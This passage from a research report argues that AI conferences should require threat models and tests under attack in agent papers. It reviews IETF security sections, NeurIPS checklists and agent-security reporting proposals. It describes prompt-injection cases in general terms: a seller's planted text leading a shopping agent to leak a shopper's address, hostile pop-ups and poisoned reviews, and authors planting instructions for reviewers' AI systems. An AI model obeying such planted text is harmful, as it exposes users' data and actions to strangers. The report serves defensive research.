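Its defences should reduce performance less than the coding agent's do. *Design Patterns* predicts little loss from fixing the plan in advance, since the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues' classification supports this, as only 5 percent of workspace tasks require the planner to react to what it reads. Yet FIDES completed 59 percent of the workspace tasks, compared with 75 percent for the unprotected planner. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the model's difficulty working with hidden variables, which better models may overcome.

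Some attacks would remain. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers. A rule that checks only the recipient would not stop a planted message from raising the amount, because the money would still go to Joe.

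## Have rules set by venues changed what authors report?

Publishing bodies' rules have changed which subjects authors write about, but it is harder to show that they changed the research itself. There are three close precedents for a rule about attackers. The oldest is the security section in Internet standards. The other two come from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, which introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019 and required statements on social effects in 2020.

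### The security section in Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards that let computers exchange email and other data. These standards appear in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which also includes discussion papers and status reports. By 1993 every RFC had to contain a section on security. In *Instructions to RFC Authors*, Postel (1993) used one sentence to tell authors to discuss the security considerations of their protocol or procedure near the end of the document. He did not say which attackers to consider or how much discussion was enough.

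The security section of Postel's own document reads in full: "This RFC raises no security issues (however, see Section 6)." Section 6 explains how to write an introduction. The security rule is in section 8, so the reference probably survived from an earlier version with different numbering. The error was harmless in a guide to page lengths and fonts, but it shows how little the rule required.

Atkinson (1997) explained in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a draft for the Internet Architecture Board, that an RFC's security considerations section was meant to tell readers about threats and discuss ways to reduce them. The draft expired, but Rescorla and Korver (2003) later published a full guide under the same title, RFC 3552, and judged that these sections had so far been "relatively weak".

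Their guide asks much more specific questions. Authors must say which attacks they have left out and why, which attacks the protocol is vulnerable to, and which it resists. They must consider at least six attacks:

- eavesdropping
- replaying a recorded message
- inserting a false message
- deleting a message
- modifying a message
- secretly relaying messages between two parties who believe they are in direct contact

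They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users.

The guide also sets a default attacker, so authors can't make a protocol look good by assuming a weak one. It assumes that the computers at both ends haven't been compromised, but that the attacker controls nearly everything between them and can read, remove, alter or forge any packet of data. Authors can't assume that a firewall will protect the protocol either. Even if they designed it for a closed network, they have to consider the whole Internet, if only to justify ruling it out, because such protocols often end up on the open Internet later. An agent that its developers have tested only in a sealed sandbox could end up there too.

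Rescorla and Korver also bar authors from simply giving the stock advice to run the protocol on top of some other secure system. Authors must specify what protection that system should provide and how secure the combination will be. A model paragraph on password logins shows the level of detail they wanted. It describes the login as secure only to the extent that an attacker would find it difficult to guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters, and then names two ways to obtain one.

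However, the IETF encourages stock answers in documents that define what administrators can monitor or change on network equipment. *Security Guidelines for IETF MIBs* provides ready-made paragraphs for them. If administrators can change any settings, the author inserts a warning that doing so without proper protection could cause trouble, so the author at least has to check whether such settings exist. But a study that simply counted warnings would count every copy of this paragraph as a separate discussion of security.

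Efforts to update the 2003 guide have had mixed success. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a revision, but it expired early the next year. Gont's draft, *Security Considerations for Transient Numeric Identifiers Employed in Network Protocols*, is marked as an update to the guide but covers a narrower subject, the temporary numbers that protocols use as labels.

### Did the sections make protocols safer?

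It is easy to check whether authors include the section. *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) lists it among the required parts of every draft. Its quality is a matter of judgement, and Rescorla and Korver's assessment of the early ones is expert opinion rather than a count.

Rescorla and Korver do give one useful example. The original specification for sending email, SMTP, predates the rule and has no security section. Its replacement has a detailed one, which warns that even fairly casual users can forge a message's sender and that SMTP alone can't prevent this. They reprinted that section and added what they thought it lacked, including material on the security of messages in transit and on spam, which the section had mentioned only by noting that spammers harvest addresses from mailing lists.

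So the rule, or at least the culture around it, got authors to describe a serious weakness that the first specification had omitted. But the new section still left out spam, the abuse most email users would have complained about, although its authors knew that spammers existed. The section also described forgery without preventing it. This is a single case, chosen for a teaching guide, so it can't show what most security sections were like.

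To find out whether the rule made protocols safer, researchers could compare the flaws later discovered in protocols from before and after it. The comparison would be hard to interpret because, over the same period, attackers became more skilled and people began using protocols for new purposes. Rescorla and Korver also note a second rule, under which the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, will generally refuse a protocol that has no strong means of checking who is communicating. That rule applies to the design itself, so it could have improved security even if nobody had read a security section.

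### Broader-impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, both good and bad. The organisers also set up a separate review track for papers that raised ethical concerns (NeurIPS, 2021).

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, examined what researchers who study attacks on machine learning wrote in these statements. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "attack", "poison" and "robust", which gave 154 candidates, and selected 91 of these by hand. All four researchers read each of the 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction, and two read each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion.

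Of the 91 papers, 88 included the required statement, and the other three included a comment that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society. The table shows what the 88 statements contained.

| Content of the statement | Statements (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Discusses a negative effect | 45 |
| Names security as a negative effect | 23 |
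| Discusses the paper's limitations | 22 |
| Names other harm to society | 13 |
| Considers the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

At least 15 of the 45 statements that discussed a negative effect mainly restated the paper, since only 30 statements overall did more than that. A study that counted only whether papers had a statement would have found 97 percent compliance without showing how many statements were mainly restatements.

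The figure for security doesn't show how many authors had considered an attack on their own system, because the most common concern was that criminals might use an attack the authors had published. The other 65 didn't necessarily overlook security, either. These researchers work on attacks and defences, and 62 of the 88 statements treated resistance to attack as a goal in itself, so many authors would have seen security as a benefit of their work.

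Albert and colleagues disapprove of that attitude. They argue that attacks can protect people from surveillance and that making a harmful system more robust is no improvement. Their judgements about authors' values required more interpretation than their count of statements. They also dropped a question about whether authors saw technology as neutral, because they couldn't answer it reliably from the text.

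Their study has no comparison group from before the rule, but the 100 highly cited older papers that Birhane and colleagues read can serve as a rough one. Only two of those papers mentioned possible negative effects, compared with about half of the 2020 statements. The samples differ in subject and fame, and people who study attacks may think of harms more easily than most, but the gap is so large that the rule probably accounts for much of it. The rule got authors to write about harm, though often briefly. The statements can't show whether anyone changed an experiment as a result.

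The sample is also weak evidence about capability researchers, because every paper in it concerned attackers or resistance to them. Their authors had already done the kind of thinking about attackers that a threat-model rule would require from the developer of a shopping agent.

### From statement to checklist

The separate statement lasted one year. For 2021, after reading authors' feedback, the organisers combined the statement with an existing reproducibility checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, NeurIPS (2021) explains that authors could now discuss negative effects wherever they fitted best in the paper, and had to answer a checklist question about them.

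The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm did. The organisers extended the limit to compensate, but authors could use the extra space for anything, including more results. Explaining how a dishonest seller might exploit a shopping agent therefore takes up space that could be used to report the agent's scores. The checklist is exempt from the limit, so authors can answer briefly there without giving up any of that space.

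### Asking for code

The reproducibility programme began in 2019 and, according to NeurIPS (2021), had three parts: a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which the wider community tried to reproduce results, and the checklist. It had an advantage over the impact statements because readers can check whether a paper links to code and can try to run it, whereas they have no similar way to check an author's claim to have considered the consequences.

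A rise in the share of papers with code would still be hard to attribute to the checklist. All three parts started in the same year, and researchers may have been sharing more code anyway. Available code can also fail to reproduce the published result, so counting links to code doesn't measure reproducibility.

The current rule is fairly mild. The NeurIPS (2026) paper template does not require authors to release code, but it does require some reasonable way for others to reproduce the work. Reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. That exception helps security researchers. The group that added hostile reviews to WebArena's shop, for example, needed a working copy of the shop. A rule about code can therefore lead to a test with an attacker, even if the rule doesn't mention attackers.

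### What NeurIPS asks of an agent paper in 2026

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, and none asks for a threat model or a result under attack. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but NeurIPS says that answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. The table covers the questions closest to the subject of attackers.

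| Question | What the guidance asks that could involve an attacker | What it says about "no" or "N/A" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | State important assumptions and how far the results are likely to generalise | Reviewers will not look on either answer favourably |
| Limitations | State strong assumptions and what happens if they fail | "N/A" means that the paper has no limitations |
| Code of ethics | Follow a code that has an item on security | "N/A" means that the authors have not reviewed the code |
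| Broader impacts | Discuss negative effects, with "security considerations" as one example | Authors must explain either answer |
| Safeguards | Describe protections for releases with a high risk of misuse | "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk |

The broader-impacts question is the only one of the five whose guidance mentions security by name, at the end of a list that includes disinformation, fairness and privacy. Under the guidance, authors should consider harm from a system that gives wrong results when used as intended, which would cover a shopping agent that relies on a false price. However, they needn't describe remote possibilities if their research is foundational. The developers of a new planning method could therefore answer "N/A" and explain that the method is general and has no particular application. That answer would be fair for some papers but a stock phrase in others.

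The limitations question may be more useful. It asks authors to name strong assumptions, say how their results would hold up if those assumptions failed, and consider how they might fail in practice. The assumption that inputs are benign is a strong one, so the checklist, read literally, already asks the developers of a shopping agent to say that they assumed every seller was honest. But none of its examples suggests an opponent. They include noiseless settings, a facial recognition system in poor light and speech-to-text software that can't handle jargon, so an author who follows them will think of accidents.

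The code of ethics has the strongest wording. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks researchers to consider whether applications of their work could open real-world security vulnerabilities and, if so, to take "concrete steps" to recommend or implement protection. That plainly applies to an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can spend money. Reviewers can refer a suspected breach to an ethics committee, which can comment on the paper but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases. Yet the checklist has only one question on the entire code, and authors who haven't reviewed the code can answer "N/A".

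The handbook does address hostile text in another setting, forbidding authors to use prompt injection to manipulate the reviewing of their papers. The organisers evidently think some authors might plant instructions for a reviewer's AI system. They have identified an attacker, a goal and the text that the attacker controls, which is much of what a threat model for a web agent would contain.

New agent benchmarks may go to a separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets. NeurIPS (2026) also tells that track's reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. ICML, ICLR and the security conferences set their own rules, so the NeurIPS rules don't determine what agent papers must contain elsewhere.

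### Making the answers public

Many language-processing conferences use a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. It also expects authors to discuss their work's limitations and possible effects on society in the paper itself. Authors who systematically fail to answer the checklist questions risk rejection without review, but a justified "no" does not count against them.

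ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the EMNLP conference would publish the completed checklists of accepted papers. Misleading answers can lead to rejection. The organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if they knew colleagues would see their answers. That is plausible, though authors might also copy the wording that got earlier papers accepted. NeurIPS also publishes its checklists with accepted papers, so anyone could search both collections for agent papers and see how often the authors mention an attacker.

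Reviewers have limited time to compare 16 answers with a paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an AI assistant that NeurIPS tested for this job in 2024. Such a tool could presumably flag cases where authors promise error bars but include none. Judging whether authors have considered the right attacker would be harder, because an attacker they never thought of would not appear in the text.

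### The shortest acceptable answer

An author in a hurry will probably write the shortest answer that a venue accepts. Postel's rule allowed a sentence denying that there were any security issues. The 2003 guide requires a much longer answer, because the author must say whether each of six named attacks is out of scope, a danger, or something the protocol resists. The NeurIPS question about broader impacts allows "N/A" and a sentence of explanation. The 2020 statement had to mention consequences but didn't have to be specific, and two-thirds of the authors in the sample mainly repeated their conclusions.

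Authors can follow a detailed rule without thinking, by copying a list of six attacks from one document to the next, much as they copy the paragraphs for network settings. But copied text that names an attack is still easier to challenge than a general denial, because a reader who knows that a protocol is vulnerable to replayed messages can point to the line that is wrong.

Stricter penalties meant to prevent empty answers could also discourage honest ones. If reviewers rejected every paper that admitted to an untested danger, authors would have a strong reason to claim that there was none. NeurIPS says it will tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and that policy seems right. Rescorla and Korver similarly accept that a protocol may not withstand every attack, as long as its authors say which ones it doesn't. ACL Rolling Review comes closest to combining leniency with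 enforcement, because it punishes missing and misleading answers but accepts unfavourable ones.

The IETF's steering group can also refuse to approve an insecure protocol, because approval would make the protocol a standard that others implement. Conferences can't easily do the same, because rejecting every paper about an insecure agent would exclude much useful research, including most papers that show how agents fail.

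## What would a workable threat-modelling requirement contain?

Conferences could ask authors which attackers they considered and what their tests show. Several groups have proposed similar reporting rules, mainly for benchmark designers, security researchers or companies about to release a product. These rules need adapting for a paper whose main result is a better shopping agent.

### Four proposals compared

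Li and colleagues propose eight items as a minimum for agent safety benchmarks. Designers would report the threat model and the agent's level of authority, how realistic the test environment is, a joint measure of safety and usefulness, how often the agent refuses harmless tasks, harm weighted by severity, variation between runs with 95 percent confidence intervals, checks on any AI judge, and the correlation with capability benchmarks. Current practice falls well short of this minimum. Of the 40 benchmarks they catalogued, three had a joint measure and two weighted harm by severity. In their wider comparison of 45 benchmarks and related tools, 26 lacked a basic figure such as the number of tasks.

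*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a six-part report for agents being prepared for release. It describes the system, the threat model, the scenarios tested, the thresholds the agent must meet, the results of offline and sandbox tests, and the plan for monitoring the agent and withdrawing it if necessary. A research team with no product could fill in the first three parts and the test results, but the thresholds and the monitoring and withdrawal plan would make little sense for most papers.

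*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to distinguish three outcomes that papers often lump together as "attack success". For example, a product description might tell a shopping agent to send the seller the shopper's address. In a model compromise, the planted text changes what the model writes. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or next action, perhaps making the agent open the seller's form. System impact means that the address reaches the seller. The paper also asks researchers to state the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence. It examined 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials, and only seven of them had tested a defence.

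*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items, many of which apply only to certain kinds of grading. Two items look like security rules. Designers must keep the agent away from the correct answers, and any AI judge must resist adversarial inputs and attempts to game the score. These rules protect the test but don't deal with a stranger who misleads the agent.

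| | Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Baek and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Safety benchmarks | Agents about to be released | Attack and defence studies | Agent benchmarks generally |
| Attacker | Threat model | Capabilities, exposed tools, sensitive data | Knowledge, access, budget, adaptation | No outside attacker |
| Agent's powers | Level of authority | Tools, memory, autonomy | Permissions | Tool versions |
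| Usefulness | Joint measure with safety | Plotted against risk | Reported beside attack success | Task completion |
| What counts as success | Harm weighted by severity | Criteria in the red-team protocol | Three levels of compromise | Passing must mean the task was done |
| Reliability | Intervals, variation between runs | Intervals, seeds, settings | Versions, starting state, records of runs | Statistical significance, frozen environment |

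All three security proposals would have authors describe the attacker and the agent's powers, and report usefulness alongside security. The proposals draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Only the checklist has evidence that using it changes results. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications, they removed errors that had inflated scores by about 33 percentage points.

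The checklist also reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of tau-bench's airline tasks, because some requests are impossible and the correct response is to leave the bookings alone. A security test scored this way would also pass an agent that shut down at the first sign of an attack.

### Adding an attacker to an existing test

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal et al., 2025) describes software that adds attacks to existing benchmarks. A simulated environment usually has one operation that sets up a task and another that carries out the agent's action and returns the next observation. The software wraps both operations, so it can insert hostile content before the observation reaches the agent. The tester writes a short configuration with three entries: the part of the world the attacker controls, the attack to use, and a rule for deciding whether it worked. To switch from a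 lying customer to a hostile product catalogue, the tester changes those entries.

DoomArena connects to tau-bench and to BrowserGym, a common interface to eight web benchmarks, including WebArena. Adding poisoned product reviews took only a few lines of code. A group that already tests its agent through BrowserGym could therefore add a dishonest seller without building a new shop.

One of the paper's illustrations exaggerates the effect of switching attackers. It reports that replacing the malicious user with a malicious catalogue in the airline environment raises attack success from 2.7 to 39.1 percent. In the paper's full results, the 2.7 percent comes from airline tasks and the 39.1 percent from retail tasks with a differently designed agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker.

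In a test of 114 WebArena tasks on an imitation of Reddit, hostile pop-ups succeeded against a GPT-4o agent on 97.4 percent of tasks. Adding a second model as a guard cut this to zero, but the guard aborted the task whenever it detected an attack, so the agent also completed no tasks under attack. Without an attack, the guarded agent completed 18.6 percent of tasks, close to the unguarded agent's 21.2 percent. A paper that left out the completion rate under attack would have made the guard look like an excellent defence.

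These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. DoomArena also saves programming time but not computing time, because running every task again with one attack doubles the number of runs. Testers typically choose from a library of ready-made attacks, which can become outdated.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The requirement below combines these proposals with earlier work and is not a published standard. Under it, papers that make stronger claims must provide more evidence.

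| What the paper claims | What it reports | What this draws on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes tasks | Who can write what the agent reads, what the agent may do, and whether any test included an attacker | The security sections in Internet standards; Li and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| The agent is fit for a use that exposes it to strangers' text and gives its actions consequences | All of the above, plus benign utility, utility under attack and attack success on the same tasks, with intervals | AgentDojo; Boisvert and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Baek and colleagues |
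| The agent or its defence is secure | All of the above, plus results against an attacker who knows the design and revises the attack within a stated budget | Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing defences; *The Attacker Moves Second*; Baek and colleagues |

The statement of assumptions takes a few sentences and no experiments. For an agent that writes proofs from a fixed library, the authors could say in one sentence that nobody outside the project can write anything the agent reads. For a shopping agent, they would have to say that sellers write the product pages and that every seller in the test was honest. Readers could then decide how much to rely on the score.

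Papers that present an agent as ready for such a use should have to include a test under attack, but the agent shouldn't have to reach a pass mark. The acceptable failure rate depends on whether the agent can spend money or only suggest a film. A pass mark would also reward teams for choosing weak attacks.

Security claims need adaptive testing because defences that stopped fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers revised those attacks. A paper should report what the attacker knew, what resources the attacker used, and the attack success rate after one attempt, ten attempts and so on up to the attempt limit. A team without the resources for this can make a narrower claim, such as that its filter blocks 20 known injections.

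Some of Li and colleagues' items are better left optional, at least for capability papers. Severity weights would help a buyer, but few security benchmarks use them, so requiring them from planning researchers would be unrealistic.

Authors may disagree with reviewers about which row of the table applies. A paper might describe its agent as "a practical shopping assistant" in the abstract and as a research prototype in the limitations section. The abstract's description should determine the row, because more people read the abstract.

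### An invented report

Suppose a team tests a web agent on 100 shopping tasks, first with honest pages and then with a hostile passage in one seller's description. The agent completes 80 tasks without the attack and 66 with it, and 8 of the 100 attacks succeed. The threat statement might read as follows.

> The agent compares products on public shopping sites and fills in forms. It holds the shopper's home address but no payment details, and it can't place an order without approval. The team assumed that one seller is dishonest and that the shopper, the other sellers, the shop's software and the agent's tools can be trusted. The dishonest seller can edit only its own titles and descriptions. It knows that agents visit the shop but doesn't see the shopper's request or know how this agent works. It wants the shopper's address. An attack succeeds when the shop's log shows that the agent submitted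 the address through the seller's form. The team wrote 20 hostile passages in advance, used each in five tasks and did not revise them. The tests do not cover false prices, hostile tools, text hidden in images or instructions that the agent saves for later.

The team should give a confidence interval for the attack success rate. Wilson's method works well for small samples and rates near zero. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

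[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

When 8 of 100 attacks succeed, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the success rate runs from 4.1 to 15.0 percent. The agent could therefore fall for anywhere from about one such attack in 25 to one in seven.

Even if no attack had succeeded, the team couldn't conclude that the rate was zero. An agent that falls for 3 percent of attacks has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of resisting 100 independent attempts. The Wilson interval, slightly more cautious here, extends to 3.7 percent. Smaller samples rule out less. In Li and colleagues' study, ten models had no successful attacks in 50 InjecAgent tests each, and their intervals still reached 7 percent. Qi and colleagues mention a limit of 0.1 percent for catastrophic events in high-risk scenarios. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent meets this limit would take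 about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe.

The Wilson interval assumes that the attempts are independent, but these aren't quite, because the team used each passage five times. If two especially good passages caused most of the successes, the true uncertainty is greater than the interval shows. The interval also applies only to fixed passages like these, not to ones that a seller keeps rewriting.

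The drop in completed tasks needs its own confidence interval, which depends on how many tasks went from completed to failed and how many went from failed to completed. For example, if an agent attempts 100 tasks on non-adversarial pages and again on adversarial ones, it might fail 18 that it had completed and complete 4 that it had failed. The drop is then 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 23 points.

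The team should also report how the two outcomes overlap. Suppose the agent finished the shopper's task in 2 of the 8 runs in which it gave away the address. Then it finished the task and kept the address private in 64 runs, which would serve as a joint measure. In another 28 runs, it kept the address private but failed the task, compared with 20 failures on honest pages. If the agent opened the seller's form in 13 runs but submitted the address in only 8, the paper should give both numbers.

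With these results, the team could claim that its agent completes about two-thirds of such tasks when a seller uses fixed hostile text, but not that the agent is secure.

### Objections

Reviewers are short of time, but they can quickly check the statement of assumptions against the paper's list of tools, and the statement would fit under the NeurIPS checklist's existing question on limitations. Judging an adaptive attack takes expertise that many reviewers of planning papers lack, so a conference might send papers that claim security to a specialist, much as NeurIPS refers ethical concerns to a committee.

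Authors may also copy their answers from other papers, as some have done under earlier rules, or have a language model write them. This is easy with a general question such as "Have you considered security?" The answer to "Which people outside the project can write text that the agent reads?" depends on the agent, so a copied answer is likely to contradict the methods section.

Responses to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist are moderately encouraging. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) covers the checklist in two paragraphs of an appendix. They explain how the researchers kept the agent away from the test data and looked for attempts to game the score, and they name the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. This response is specific and useful, though it doesn't go through the checklist item by item. It also doesn't mention outside attackers, perhaps because the checklist doesn't cover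 them.

A team could choose weak attacks to make its agent look safe. The best safeguard is probably to show that the same attacks work on some other agent, because an attack that fails against every agent is better evidence that the attack is weak than that the agents are safe. Li and colleagues had to use InjecAgent's stronger setting because the basic attacks almost never worked on most of their models and so couldn't distinguish between them. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends a similar safeguard for ordinary tasks, an automatic solver that proves each task is possible. A team could still choose an attack that works only on an obsolete model, so the paper should name the comparison model and its date.

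The requirement would be harder for small groups to meet than for companies. In the invented example, the attack test needs 100 extra runs, though a group could attack only a sample of its tasks and report the resulting wider interval. Adaptive testing costs much more, so well-funded teams would find it easier to claim security. This is unfair in one sense, but unsupported security claims would be worse for anyone who relied on them.

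The hardest objection concerns flaws that attackers can still exploit. Qi and colleagues advise authors to publish overall results and cleaned-up records of runs, but to withhold attack text and sensitive tool settings that others could immediately misuse. Baek and colleagues want releases to include prompts, permissions and records of runs where possible, so that others can inspect and repeat the work. Authors could satisfy most of both requests by publishing the rates and the method at once, sending working attacks privately to the affected developers and the reviewers, and releasing the attack text on a date fixed in advance. Without a fixed date, authors might never release the text, because developers have no complete fix for prompt injection. Attacks that are already public need no delay.

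### Who could enforce it

Conferences could introduce the statement of assumptions most easily, by adding a sentence to their instructions. They have less influence over stronger claims, because companies can announce an agent in a blog post or system card that no reviewer sees.

Leaderboard hosts are better placed to require tests under attack. They control the number that capability teams compete over, and they could report utility under attack beside it. If the host ran the same attacks on every entry, teams couldn't choose weak attacks, and small groups wouldn't have to build their own. Hosts need to check entries more closely anyway. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, inadequate tests had made 24 percent of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect. The main difficulty is maintaining the attacks.

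Funders could pay for that upkeep and make a threat statement a condition of a grant. That condition would apply only to researchers they support, which excludes most work at the large AI companies. The US National Science Foundation is a partner in the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's AI centre, CAISI, launched in February 2026. According to Executive Gov, a news site on government contracting, the initiative's priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These could lead to better tests, but none sets rules for what research papers must report.

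Buyers have the most direct interest in what a threat-modelling requirement contains. A company choosing an agent can demand a test of the finished product, with the permissions it will have in use, and refuse to buy without one. The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's initiative may lead to guidance that influences procurement and supplier checks. Such guidance would put pressure on vendors first, and on researchers only if vendors started looking for methods that had already survived an attack.

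Standards bodies can give everyone else a common vocabulary. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI has asked companies how they measure and improve the security of their agents. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce them. Its categories include most of what a threat statement needs. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. For now, authors can use its terms but are not required to.

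Work at the IETF is at an earlier stage. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Chen's presentation from the telecoms company China Mobile, proposes scoring agents out of 100 across four areas. The weights are 23, 27, 25 and 27 percent, which add up to 102. This is easy to correct, but combining everything into one score is a more serious problem. Prompt injection is one of three measures listed under interaction security. If those three count equally, an agent that failed every injection test would lose only nine points. The slides give trial scores for two agents, 9.09 for OpenClaw and 57.06 for Hermes. They omit how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacks adapted to the agent, so a buyer could learn more from the invented report above.

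Regulators can impose penalties, but their rules mostly apply to products. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust and cybersecure, including against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's behaviour. The timetable for these rules has been in doubt since the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately carry out adversarial testing. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't require a university group to attack its experimental shopping agent. Even a commercial version would probably fall outside the high-risk rules unless it did something on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness.
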